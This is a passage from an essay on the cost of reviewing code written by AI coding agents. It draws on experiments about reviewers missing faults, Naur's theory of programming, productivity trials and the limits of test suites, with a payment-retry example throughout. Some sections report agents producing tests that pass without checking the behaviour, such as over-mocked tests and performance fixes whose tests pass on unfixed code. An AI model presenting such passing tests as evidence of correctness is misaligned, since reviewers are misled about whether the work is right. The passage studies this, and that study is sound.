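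Skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable association with success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair. Their success rate rose from 27.8 percent in the first half of the session to 51.4 percent in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. The share of cases in which they did any additional checking stayed at about 92 percent, so the improvement came from better checks.

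These participants had some advantages over the shop's reviewer. Each task was a single function with written requirements, and nothing important was in another file. But the tasks had no real consequences, and one participant said they didn't seem worth much effort for that reason. A professional handling payments might check the code more carefully.

Reviewers also miss faults in code written by people. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a University of California, Berkeley thesis on software vulnerabilities, describes an experiment in which 30 paid reviewers searched a web publishing system for security weaknesses. It seems to be the same experiment that Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) published as *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*. The reviewers' overall effectiveness was low and varied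 widely, and neither experience nor education predicted it. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that developers often miss even well-known, easily detected weaknesses. Finding security faults can require specialist knowledge, so these results may not apply to ordinary mistakes like a wrong retry count.

The complexity of the code also matters. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision to the code. The study varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and it accounted for whether the revision was correct. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, a statistically significant difference (p < .05). Chance alone would seldom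 produce a difference that large, but the significance level does not show how large the difference was in practice.

A working team should not expect to match these percentages. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) notes that experiments on review often use small changes from systems the participants do not know, with no real purpose and no contact between author and reviewer. Familiarity with the codebase should help a real reviewer, while larger changes and competing work should make review harder. Reviewers at work also do more than read. Gullstrand Heander (2025) followed ten developers through 34 reviews as they thought aloud, and describes an early phase of establishing context and a later phase of analysing the change. The developers also decided whether to look for more information, run the code themselves or check the CI results. For the payment change, a reviewer who opened the checkout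 file would have a much better chance than one who read the diff twice.

### Automation bias and fluent code

One explanation for these misses is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In a randomised experiment cited by the report, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Checking the payment client also takes more effort than approving the diff with one click.

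In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people accept a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the automation did not address. Spinellis's examples of omission include a missing error handler, which is also why the shop loses its orders.

People do not always defer to machines, though. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and of the United States Military Academy at West Point identified something, received advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The task did not involve code, and the experiment measured only errors of commission, so it would not have detected an omission like failing to notice a missing handler.

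Spinellis also makes two arguments that do not depend on people trusting machines. Before AI assistance, programmers usually could not change unfamiliar code successfully without understanding it, so doing the work tested their understanding. A reviewer can approve an agent's change after CI has passed without facing any such test, and may still believe that they understand the change. Spinellis connects this with research in which people greatly overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices.

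The other argument is that errors are harder to notice in fluent code. People make mistakes for many reasons, including slips, overload, and misapplied rules, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author may notice the result. A language model produces code by choosing likely continuations, so its code tends to look plausible even when it is wrong. If an engineer writes a clumsy retry loop with an odd variable name and a half-finished comment, the reviewer has a reason to slow down. The agent's seven lines are just as wrong but have none of these signs. Spinellis argues this from psychology and from how models work, without an experiment on reviewers.

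Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported difference between participants' decisions on revisions labelled "AI" and those labelled "human", and no good evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity. This is evidence against a simple form of automation bias in which the word "AI" makes reviewers more trusting, though the study could have missed a small effect. It has little bearing on the fluency argument, because the label changed only the code's stated origin. To test fluency, researchers would need to put the same fault into tidy code and clumsy code, with no label on either, and compare how often reviewers found it.

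Other experiments with labels have mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which 37 students accepted machine-labelled pull requests slightly less often than others, and another in which 28 students inspected and repaired code differently after learning that a language model had written it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by as much as 60 percent for one complex passage. The length of their eye movements between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The researchers did not measure whether participants found more faults, so the study does not show whether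 the extra time was useful.

Interviews from the same experiment suggest that reviewers may lose useful information when they can no longer infer intentions from code. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, because somebody had gone to the trouble of writing it, but that the same complexity from an AI would just look strange. Some participants who trusted AI expected fewer logical errors from it and paid more attention to style and consistency. In the shop example, a reviewer with those priorities would approve of the loop's style and miss the double charge.

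Singh and colleagues' finding on complexity fits Spinellis's argument about understanding better than the argument about fluency. Participants made more false acceptances where the code was harder to follow, and polished code can still be hard to follow. But the payment change would probably count as simple in such an experiment, because its difficulty lies in how it interacts with two files outside the diff. A reviewer who takes more care when code looks complicated would have little reason to take extra care here.

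Trust may also depend on what the agent has done recently, which an experiment with a single labelled revision cannot measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, occasional mistakes by a usually correct agent could be harder to catch, even for reviewers who have recently seen it fail.

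## Why understanding unfamiliar code can cost more than writing it

A reviewer who understood the shop's payment code would catch all three faults in the retry change. Understanding code here means having a mental model good enough to predict what the code will do, explain why it works that way, and change it without breaking something else. For the payment code, that includes knowing how the client makes its identifiers and which errors the checkout code catches.

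How much of the code a person needs to understand depends on the task. Someone reviewing the retry loop can ignore how the shop calculates tax. But even this limited understanding takes time to build, while the agent wrote its seven lines in moments. If understanding the code takes longer than writing those lines by hand, a team that reviews properly saves no time by delegating.

### Naur's argument

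In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

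In one of the two cases Naur starts from, a group of programmers had written a compiler and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the annotated program text, written design discussions and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler, which the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years its original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

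The other case was a 200,000-line system for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed and repaired it had worked on it for years and diagnosed faults almost entirely from the program text and what they already knew. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had full documentation and guidance, but regularly had problems that the experienced group could easily solve.

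According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program know three things that documents cannot fully convey: how its parts correspond to things in the world, why each part is the way it is, and how best to fit in a new demand. The last requires seeing how the demand resembles what the program already does. Naur claims that nobody can write down the criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for faces or tunes. If he is right, no document can contain the theory, and newcomers have to acquire it by working with people who have it. Naur considers a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone.

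In the payment client, for example, making a new identifier on every call was safe because the shop called the client once per order, but the code doesn't record that reason. An engineer writing the retry loop might have missed it too, but would have come away with at least a partial theory of the new code. When an agent writes the loop, there may be no person who has even a partial theory of it.

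Some people who build coding agents describe the same difficulty. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them from 12 organisations for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*. One said that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth. An engineer can ask a colleague why the code looks the way it does, "but the model has no way to ask".

Naur's two cases show only that particular documents failed, not that every possible document would. He also weakens his conclusion by adding that reviving a program is at best costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. He thereby concedes that people can build some theory from the text, and a different theory could be enough for a reviewer if it predicted the code's behaviour correctly.

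Barn and Clark object that one program may have several theories, and that people must be able to state these separately from the program. They argue that if a theory can be tested against the requirements only through the finished program, the test comes too late in development. At the shop, the author of the payment client and the staff who work through the reconciliation queue probably have different theories of what a timeout means. The retry change depended on both theories, and stating them beforehand would have helped.

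Naur's premise about resemblance is also less convincing now. Software can recognise faces without anyone having written down the criteria, so knowledge that is hard to put into written rules need not belong only to people. An agent that has read the whole codebase might recognise that a new demand resembles an existing feature. But the engineer responsible for the change would still have to acquire that knowledge. Naur's argument now supports only the weaker claim that program text leaves out things its readers need and that recovering them takes work.

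### When delegation saves effort

A simple inequality shows when that work cancels out the benefit of using an agent:

```
specifying + understanding + correcting < writing
```

Delegation saves effort only when this condition holds. Each term measures engineers' time, which includes the agent's running time only if someone waits for it. "Writing" includes learning whatever the engineer needs to know to write the code, and "correcting" is an average over all changes, including those that need no correction.

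Take two changes at the shop. The routine one adds the customer's phone number to the order confirmation page and to a dozen tests of that page. The subtle one is the payment retry. The minutes below are invented, but they show what matters:

| Engineer's minutes | Phone number, by hand | Phone number, delegated | Payment retry, by hand | Payment retry, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the surrounding code | 5 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
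| Choosing a design | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Typing and testing | 45 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Specifying the task | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Working out what the agent did | 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Correcting it, on average | 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 24 | 90 | 100 |

For the phone number, most of the work is typing, which the agent takes over. One result in five needs 20 minutes of correction, which averages four minutes, and the engineer still saves more than half an hour. For the payment retry, the hour spent learning how the client, the provider and the checkout code treat a timeout is unavoidable either way. The agent saves 30 minutes of design and typing, but specifying the task, working out the agent's design and correcting it take 40. (Half the results need 30 minutes of correction.)

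An engineer who already knows the payment code skips the hour in both cases and would also know to tell the agent to reuse the identifier. If that cut the chance of a correction to one in ten, delegating would take 28 minutes and writing by hand 30, which is about the same. So the time saved depends less on the length of the change than on how much of the work was typing and what the engineer already knew.

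If the reviewer never learns the surrounding code, the task takes only 15 minutes, ten to specify it and five to read the diff, for an apparent saving of 75 minutes. But suppose the double charge then reaches customers half the time, and each time it takes an eight-hour day to find the fault, refund people and repair the code. That adds 240 minutes on average, for a total of 255. Different people may also do this work. An engineer who delegates the retry and leaves a colleague to review it spends only ten minutes, so the agent seems very fast to that engineer. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that the burden of review had moved from the person upstream to the person downstream.

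### Why checking a diff is unlike checking an answer

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than producing it, as many people expect. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. Computer scientists call the pair of factors a certificate, which is evidence that lets somebody confirm an answer quickly without repeating the search. The complexity class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a computer can check efficiently.

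A diff usually comes with no certificate, meaning nothing that makes its correctness quick to check. A reader can confirm the factors with one multiplication, because the question is exact and the answer settles it. The seven lines of the payment change offer no such shortcut, so the reviewer has to consider every pattern of lost replies and every caller of `take_payment`, and work out requirements that nobody wrote down.

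A short piece of evidence is often enough to prove a fault. One case that the payment change mishandles, such as a reply lost after the provider has taken the money, is enough to reject it, and anyone who opens the payment client can confirm the fault in a minute. Review may feel easier than it is partly because a fault looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out. The closest equivalent for justifying approval is a machine-checked proof, which covers only the properties in its specification.

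An agent could also supply smaller certificates, such as a list of every call to `take_payment` with the errors each caller catches, and a link to the line where the payment client sets its identifier. The reviewer could check each item by opening the file. At the shop, the list would have exposed the lost orders and the link the double charge. Such evidence reduces the work of understanding the code but doesn't eliminate it. A text search for callers can miss code that reaches the function indirectly, for example through a name stored in a settings file, and a reviewer needs some knowledge of the codebase to suspect that such code exists.

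### What people understand of code they prompted

People also learn about code by writing it, and experiments have begun to measure how much of that learning is lost when a model writes the code instead. The most direct test, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), compared code that people had written themselves, code they had prompted a model to write, and code they had never seen.

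The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java. Each of the three tasks required a single method: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant did one task unaided, did another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. They learned which condition applied only after reading the description, and they did not know that a test of understanding would follow. Both programs they produced had to pass the researchers' tests.

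The experimenter then planted faults in the code, such as a number off by one, a reversed condition or a plus changed to a minus. There were four faults in each of the participants' own programs and five in the unseen program, a correct solution the researchers had prepared. Participants had the task description and an example, and marked the lines they thought were wrong.

| | Wrote it themselves | Prompted a model | Had never seen it |
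|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, estimated by a statistical model | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The statistical model adjusted for the task, the order of tasks, and participants' skill and experience. All the differences in time per fault were statistically significant, though the difference between self-written and prompted code was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043). People therefore understood code they had prompted for quite well, but not as well as code they had written themselves.

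Participants didn't consistently notice the gap. Before the fault hunt, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of the two programs equally, and 12 rated their understanding of their own code higher. They also didn't check the prompted code more carefully to make up for having written less of it. Screen recordings showed similar checks in both conditions, with 25 participants running the test suite on their own code and 27 on the prompted code. In interviews, ten admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially.

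In an analysis that was not planned in advance, participants took longer to find each fault if more of their final code came directly from the model, or if they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts. An engineer who gives a coding agent a bug report and accepts the result does a lot of both.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that understanding code took longer than writing it. Programming took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds unaided and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the model. Adding the fault hunt brings the totals to 26 minutes 44 seconds and 17 minutes 4 seconds, so people who used the model still finished nearly ten minutes sooner. Searching an unseen method for faults took only about four minutes. On tasks this small, the times favour delegation, at least if missing a few more faults is acceptable.

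Each task involved a single method, so participants had little surrounding code to learn, which is the largest part of the effort in the invented figures for the payment retry. The chat model was also weak by late-2026 standards. It had 32 billion parameters, and the researchers ran it on their own hardware with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On the grading task it failed ten times out of ten when given only the description, so participants had to get involved. A stronger model might leave people with less understanding because they would do less, or with more because its code would be closer to what they expected. The comparison with unseen code is also slightly uneven because that code contained an extra fault.

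The planted faults also gave authors an advantage they would not have in practice. Participants said they recognised 59.3 percent of the faults they found in their own code, and 34.3 percent of those they found in prompted code, by remembering the original line. When an agent makes a mistake, there is no earlier correct version to remember, so an engineer who watched it write the payment loop would remember the loop with the double charge already in it. Someone reviewing a colleague's agent-written pull request has no memory of the code at all, like participants in the unseen condition, who missed a third of the faults in a single method.

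Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, tested understanding with questions instead of planted faults. Their 69 participants were 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each participant did one task with AI and another without, with up to 75 minutes for each. The tasks, such as extending a Snake game or building a program to manage a gift list, were larger than a single method. After each task, a language model wrote questions about the participant's own code, and the researchers discarded the trivial and meaningless ones. Participants could look at the code while answering but could not use AI.

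With AI, the median participant completed 84 percent of the task, compared with 35 percent without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5 percent with AI and 100 percent without. After adjusting for the task, participants' experience and the amount of code, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. This may be an underestimate, because many participants answered everything correctly without AI and could not have scored higher. Participants also seemed to answer more slowly after using AI, but that difference did not hold up once the analysis accounted for session order.

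The loss was greatest where AI helped most. On a task that asked master's students to write a test suite from scratch, the average share of correct answers fell from 93 to 55 percent. Undergraduates showed almost no loss. Only about a dozen master's students did this task, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, it suggests that when reviewing code, engineers may understand least about the changes that an agent completed most easily.

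Neither experiment required much knowledge of a large existing program. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) came closer by having 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. With GitHub Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in about 11 minutes instead of about 21, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. Their scores on questions about the codebase were 7.9 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.3 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour in the same codebase, so their scores might have been expected to rise.

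When using Copilot, students who understood the code better went back to look at code after writing or inserting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. The others spent nearly three times as much of their session reading Copilot's responses. Going back to the code may build understanding, or students who already understand more may find it easier to go back, and a sample of 15 is too small to tell which.

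Oertel and colleagues summarise two further experiments with similar results. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had asked the AI to write code for them. Balepur and colleagues studied 54 students and found that those who built a website with a coding agent remembered much less about their code, and were worse at explaining what parts of it were for, than those who used a chatbot. The second comparison is more relevant to pull requests, because chatbot users at least have to put the code in place themselves.

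### Trials of whether AI saves time overall

If understanding code often took more time than AI saved in writing it, developers should take longer overall when they use AI. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, looked for this effect in a 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

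Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The result is consistent with understanding code taking more effort than writing it, since people who already know a codebase well can write changes quickly. But the trial compared total times, so the slowdown doesn't show that understanding the AI's code was the cause. The trial used tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is now historical.

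METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the original trial finished tasks an estimated 18 percent faster with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower). The 47 new recruits were an estimated 4 percent faster (confidence interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower).

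Even these estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent across the whole sample and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have had some sense of which tasks to delegate, although they misjudged the overall benefit in the earlier trial.

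Estimates for mid-2026 are much higher but depend on assumptions about the value of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic, based on the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. If engineers merged some of that code without understanding it, they may have postponed some of the work it requires.

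### Whether AI explanations lower the cost

A model that can write unfamiliar code can also explain it, which might reduce the effort needed to understand it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 computer science students. Each student read six pieces of Java code, each roughly 30 to 70 lines long, and could ask Google's Gemini about three of them. After each piece, they answered four questions without AI.

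While participants worked, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and they pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task demands more attention, so the delay indicates mental workload. Reaction times were 11.2 percent longer with AI, although participants did not report a significantly higher workload. The slowdown was smaller but still present when they later answered the questions without Gemini. Average scores were 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

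So the explanations added effort without measurably improving understanding. However, the experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement, because the code was short and participants got full marks on about half the tasks. It also set a minimum reading time for each piece, which limited how much time an explanation could save. A reviewer facing a large codebase might benefit much more from being told where to look.

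Most of the students treated Gemini's explanation as a guide and checked it against the code, especially when the code was complicated. About a quarter let it largely replace reading the code, and one of them said they had missed vital information as a result. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues similarly found that poor explanations made programmers less accurate at judging assertions.

An explanation's content probably matters more than whether an AI wrote it. A reviewer who reads only "The customer pays once" has to trust the agent, but one who reads "The client makes a new identifier on every call", with a link to the line, can confirm it in seconds. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of explanation on a change that spans several files.

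### Comprehension debt

When a team merges code that nobody understands well enough to maintain, it takes on what some researchers call comprehension debt. The term extends the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor, which compares shipping immature code to borrowing money because it saves time now but takes more time later. Lyu and colleagues define comprehension debt as the understanding a team knowingly puts off. Others use the related term "cognitive debt" for any gap between what people understand about a program and what they need to understand for their work, including gaps they haven't noticed.

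In the payment example, the debt is the hour of learning that the reviewer skipped. If another engineer later has to add refunds to the payment code, they will need that hour and perhaps longer, since the agent's session may be gone and nobody may be able to explain why the loop is written as it is. But it's also possible that nobody will ever need to learn the code. If the shop changes payment providers next month and deletes it, skipping the hour will have saved time, though some customers may have been charged twice in the meantime. Putting off understanding can therefore be sensible for code that is short-lived, easily tested or unimportant. Eleven of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they were more comfortable delegating roughly this kind of task.

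Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described debts that had grown out of necessity. One said that a week's commits used to be a few hundred lines but could now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another knew there was "a landmine" in the AI-generated code but had to keep moving. The interviewees build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies, so they may be further along in using agents than ordinary teams.

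In the survey, 80 practitioners also rated possible remedies. Handing maintenance back to an AI, with tests to catch regressions, was rated effective by 53.9 percent. Keeping the specifications and tests, so that an agent can regenerate the code when needed, was rated effective by 67.1 percent. A remedy for a related problem, writing down recurring pitfalls and historical constraints for agents to reuse, was rated much higher, at 83.8 percent. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure whether any of the remedies worked.

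The experiments tested people minutes after the code was finished and found that they understood somewhat less of it when a model had written it for them. They did not measure how fast this gap grows as changes build on one another, or how much work it eventually takes to close. Oertel and colleagues list this as an open question, and answering it would require following teams and codebases for months.

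Regenerating code is close to what Naur recommended in 1985. He thought a new team should usually discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh, because fitting a theory to somebody else's text is slow and frustrating. But he expected the new team to build its own theory as it worked. An agent that regenerates the shop's payment code would have only the specification and the tests to work from. Neither refers to the reconciliation queue, and the only test of retries would still pass if the agent wrote the same faulty loop again.

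## What a passing test suite shows

The agent's retry test and the rest of the shop's test suite pass even though the payment loop is faulty. A reviewer can learn something from those passes, but how much depends on which inputs the tests use and how they check the results.

Slightly simplified, the agent's test looks like this:

```python
def test_retries_after_timeouts():
    use_client(StandIn(TIMEOUT, TIMEOUT, RECEIPT))
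    result = take_payment(order)
    assert result == RECEIPT
```

The last line compares the result with the receipt from the stand-in payment client, and the test fails if the two differ.

### Where the expected result comes from

Testers call whatever determines whether a result is right a "test oracle". In the agent's test, the oracle is the last line. Computer scientists call the difficulty of choosing the expected result the oracle problem. An order's correct total is easy to calculate, but the right outcome for a payment that never gets a reply depends on the shop's unwritten rule about the reconciliation queue, so an agent writing a test for this case would have to guess.

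Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, examined 33 studies and benchmarks that use tests to judge patches (code changes meant to fix a problem). They note that the oracle, which determines whether a result counts as correct, may be an existing test, a new test written from the requirement, a reference version of the code, or a person's judgement. Running more tests samples more of the program's behaviour but does not make the expected results more reliable. A thousand tests written on the assumption that three attempts are enough would all pass with the agent's loop.

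A test can still be good evidence on a narrow point. Before the change, `take_payment` raised a `PaymentTimeout` error on the first timeout, so the agent's test fails on the old code and passes on the new. This shows that the agent added some retrying. A reviewer can make the same check on any pull request by running its new tests against the old code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that for 17 of 28 performance fixes written by agents and merged by maintainers, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code. This is not very surprising, because ordinary tests check results and don't measure speed, but it means that those passes were no evidence that the fixes worked. When the researchers measured 30 of the merged fixes, nine gave no significant gain or made performance worse.

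Evidence for "nothing else changes" comes from regression tests, which check behaviour that should stay the same. The shop's existing tests serve this purpose, but only for code that they run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the changed lines in Java projects and 27.0 percent in Python projects. In 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so they would have passed almost regardless of what the agent had written there. Where agents included their own tests, these ran additional changed lines in 35.9 percent of the Java pull requests and 22.5 percent of the Python ones. The data come from AIDev and predate current agents, which may do better.

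### Running a line and checking its effect

Those figures are based on coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests. The agent's test runs every line of the new `take_payment` except the one that raises `PaymentFailed`. It runs the `client.charge` line three times. The double charge happens on that line, but a coverage tool would only mark it as covered.

The agent could easily reach full coverage by adding a test in which the stand-in times out every time and `take_payment` must raise `PaymentFailed`. That test would pass too, and all three faults would remain. It would also make the lost orders harder to fix, because it requires the new error. As Wu and colleagues point out, a test can run a changed line without checking the behaviour the line affects.

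Mutation testing measures the checking more directly. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests against each altered version, called a mutant. If the tests still pass, they cannot tell the mutant from the original. Here are five mutants of the payment loop:

| Planted change | Agent's test | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `range(3)` becomes `range(2)` | Fails | The loop gives up before the receipt arrives |
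| `range(3)` becomes `range(4)` | Passes | The receipt arrives on the third attempt either way |
| `order.total` becomes `0` | Passes | The stand-in ignores the amount |
| `raise PaymentFailed` becomes `raise PaymentTimeout` | Passes | The test never runs this line |
| `continue` becomes `pass` | Passes | The loop behaves exactly as before |

No test could catch the last mutant, because it doesn't change what the program does. Testers call such mutants equivalent and leave them out of the score. No tool can identify all of them, for the same reason that no tool can always tell whether any two programs behave the same. The agent's test catches one of the other four mutants, and it would pass even if the shop charged its customers nothing.

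Two of the mutants that the test misses are better than the agent's code. One makes four attempts, which matches the description, and the other raises `PaymentTimeout`, which would send unpaid orders back to the reconciliation queue. So a missed mutant shows only that the tests can't distinguish it from the agent's code, and an engineer still has to decide which version is right. To check the retry count, the shop needs a test in which the stand-in times out three times and then returns a receipt. The agent's loop would fail this test, and a loop with four attempts would pass. A loop with five attempts would also pass, so in a second test the stand-in should time out four times, and the test should check that `take_payment` gives up.

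*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) suggests that high coverage is better evidence of good tests when the tests were written from correct code. Coverage had a moderate correlation with how well the tests detected bugs when language models wrote them from correct code, but a weak one when the code already contained the bug. A reviewer of an agent's pull request does not know whether the tests were written from correct code.

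### What the simulated payment client hides

Mutation testing of `take_payment` would not reveal the double charge, because the cause is in the payment client. Mutating the client would not help either, because the agent's test replaces the whole client, including the line that makes a new identifier for every request. The test would pass whatever that line did. The replacement also keeps no record of money taken.

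Programmers often call such a replacement a mock. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and nobody wants a test suite that charges real cards. To find the double charge, the test has to keep the shop's own client and replace only the provider:

```python
def test_customer_pays_once():
    provider = FakeProvider(lost_replies=2)  # takes the money, loses the reply
    connect_client_to(provider)
    take_payment(order)
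    assert provider.charges_for(order) == 1
```

With the agent's loop, the fake provider charges the customer for both requests whose replies are lost and again for the third, so the test finds three charges and fails. But this works only if the fake treats identifiers as the real provider does. If whoever wrote the fake wrongly assumed that the provider recognises a repeated request by its order number, the fake would charge once, the test would pass, and customers would still pay three times.

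Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, make the same point about mocks in general, and add that mocks tend to stop matching the real code as it changes. They examined 1.2 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 projects where developers had set up coding agents. Of the agent commits that changed tests, 36 percent added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the other commits that changed tests. The gap was smaller in projects where agents were most active, at 36 to 28 percent. Other authors also used fakes, which are simplified working versions like the provider above, more than agents did. Hora and Robbes identified mocks and fakes from words such as "mock" and "fake" in the code, and did not check whether the tests with mocks missed more faults.

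Neither version of the payment test would catch the lost orders. To catch them, a test has to run the checkout code with a provider that never replies, and then check the reconciliation queue.

### What many passes say about the failure rate

In one special case, passing tests do put a number on how often a program fails. Suppose a fraction p of real payments would go wrong, and the shop tests n payments that it has drawn independently and at random from real use. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run:

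```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n                          (for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
```

If all n test payments pass, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 payments, the bound is 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 payments, and a shop that handles 100,000 payments a month could still have up to ten failures a month within that bound.

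Suppose the provider takes the money but its reply is lost in one payment out of 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 payments would contain no such case 37 percent of the time, and the shop would need to sample about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5 percent. The test would also have to count charges, since these figures apply only to failures it can detect.

This bound on the failure rate does not apply to tests that people or agents pick by hand, however many there are. The agent chose its one input with its own loop in mind. Somebody could write 30,000 payment tests in which the provider always replies at once, and all of them would pass without testing how the code handles timeouts. Hand-picked tests can, however, find a fault that somebody has thought of with far fewer tests. A tester who suspects that replies can get lost needs only one test to find the double charge, while random sampling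 might need thousands.

For the most demanding systems, random testing is impractical too. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* mentions a figure of 10⁻¹² failures per hour for some railway applications. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take three trillion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 million years. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion about life-critical software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A shop can tolerate a much higher failure rate, but it changes its code every day, and each change to the payment code makes the previous sample less relevant.

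### How many passing patches are wrong

Benchmarks for coding agents give an estimate of how often wrong changes pass real test suites. The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from pull requests in open-source projects. Developers wrote them to check one particular fix, and an agent's fix may go wrong in ways they never considered. Researchers use the term "plausible-but-wrong patch" for a change that passes the available tests but behaves incorrectly. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on such patches.

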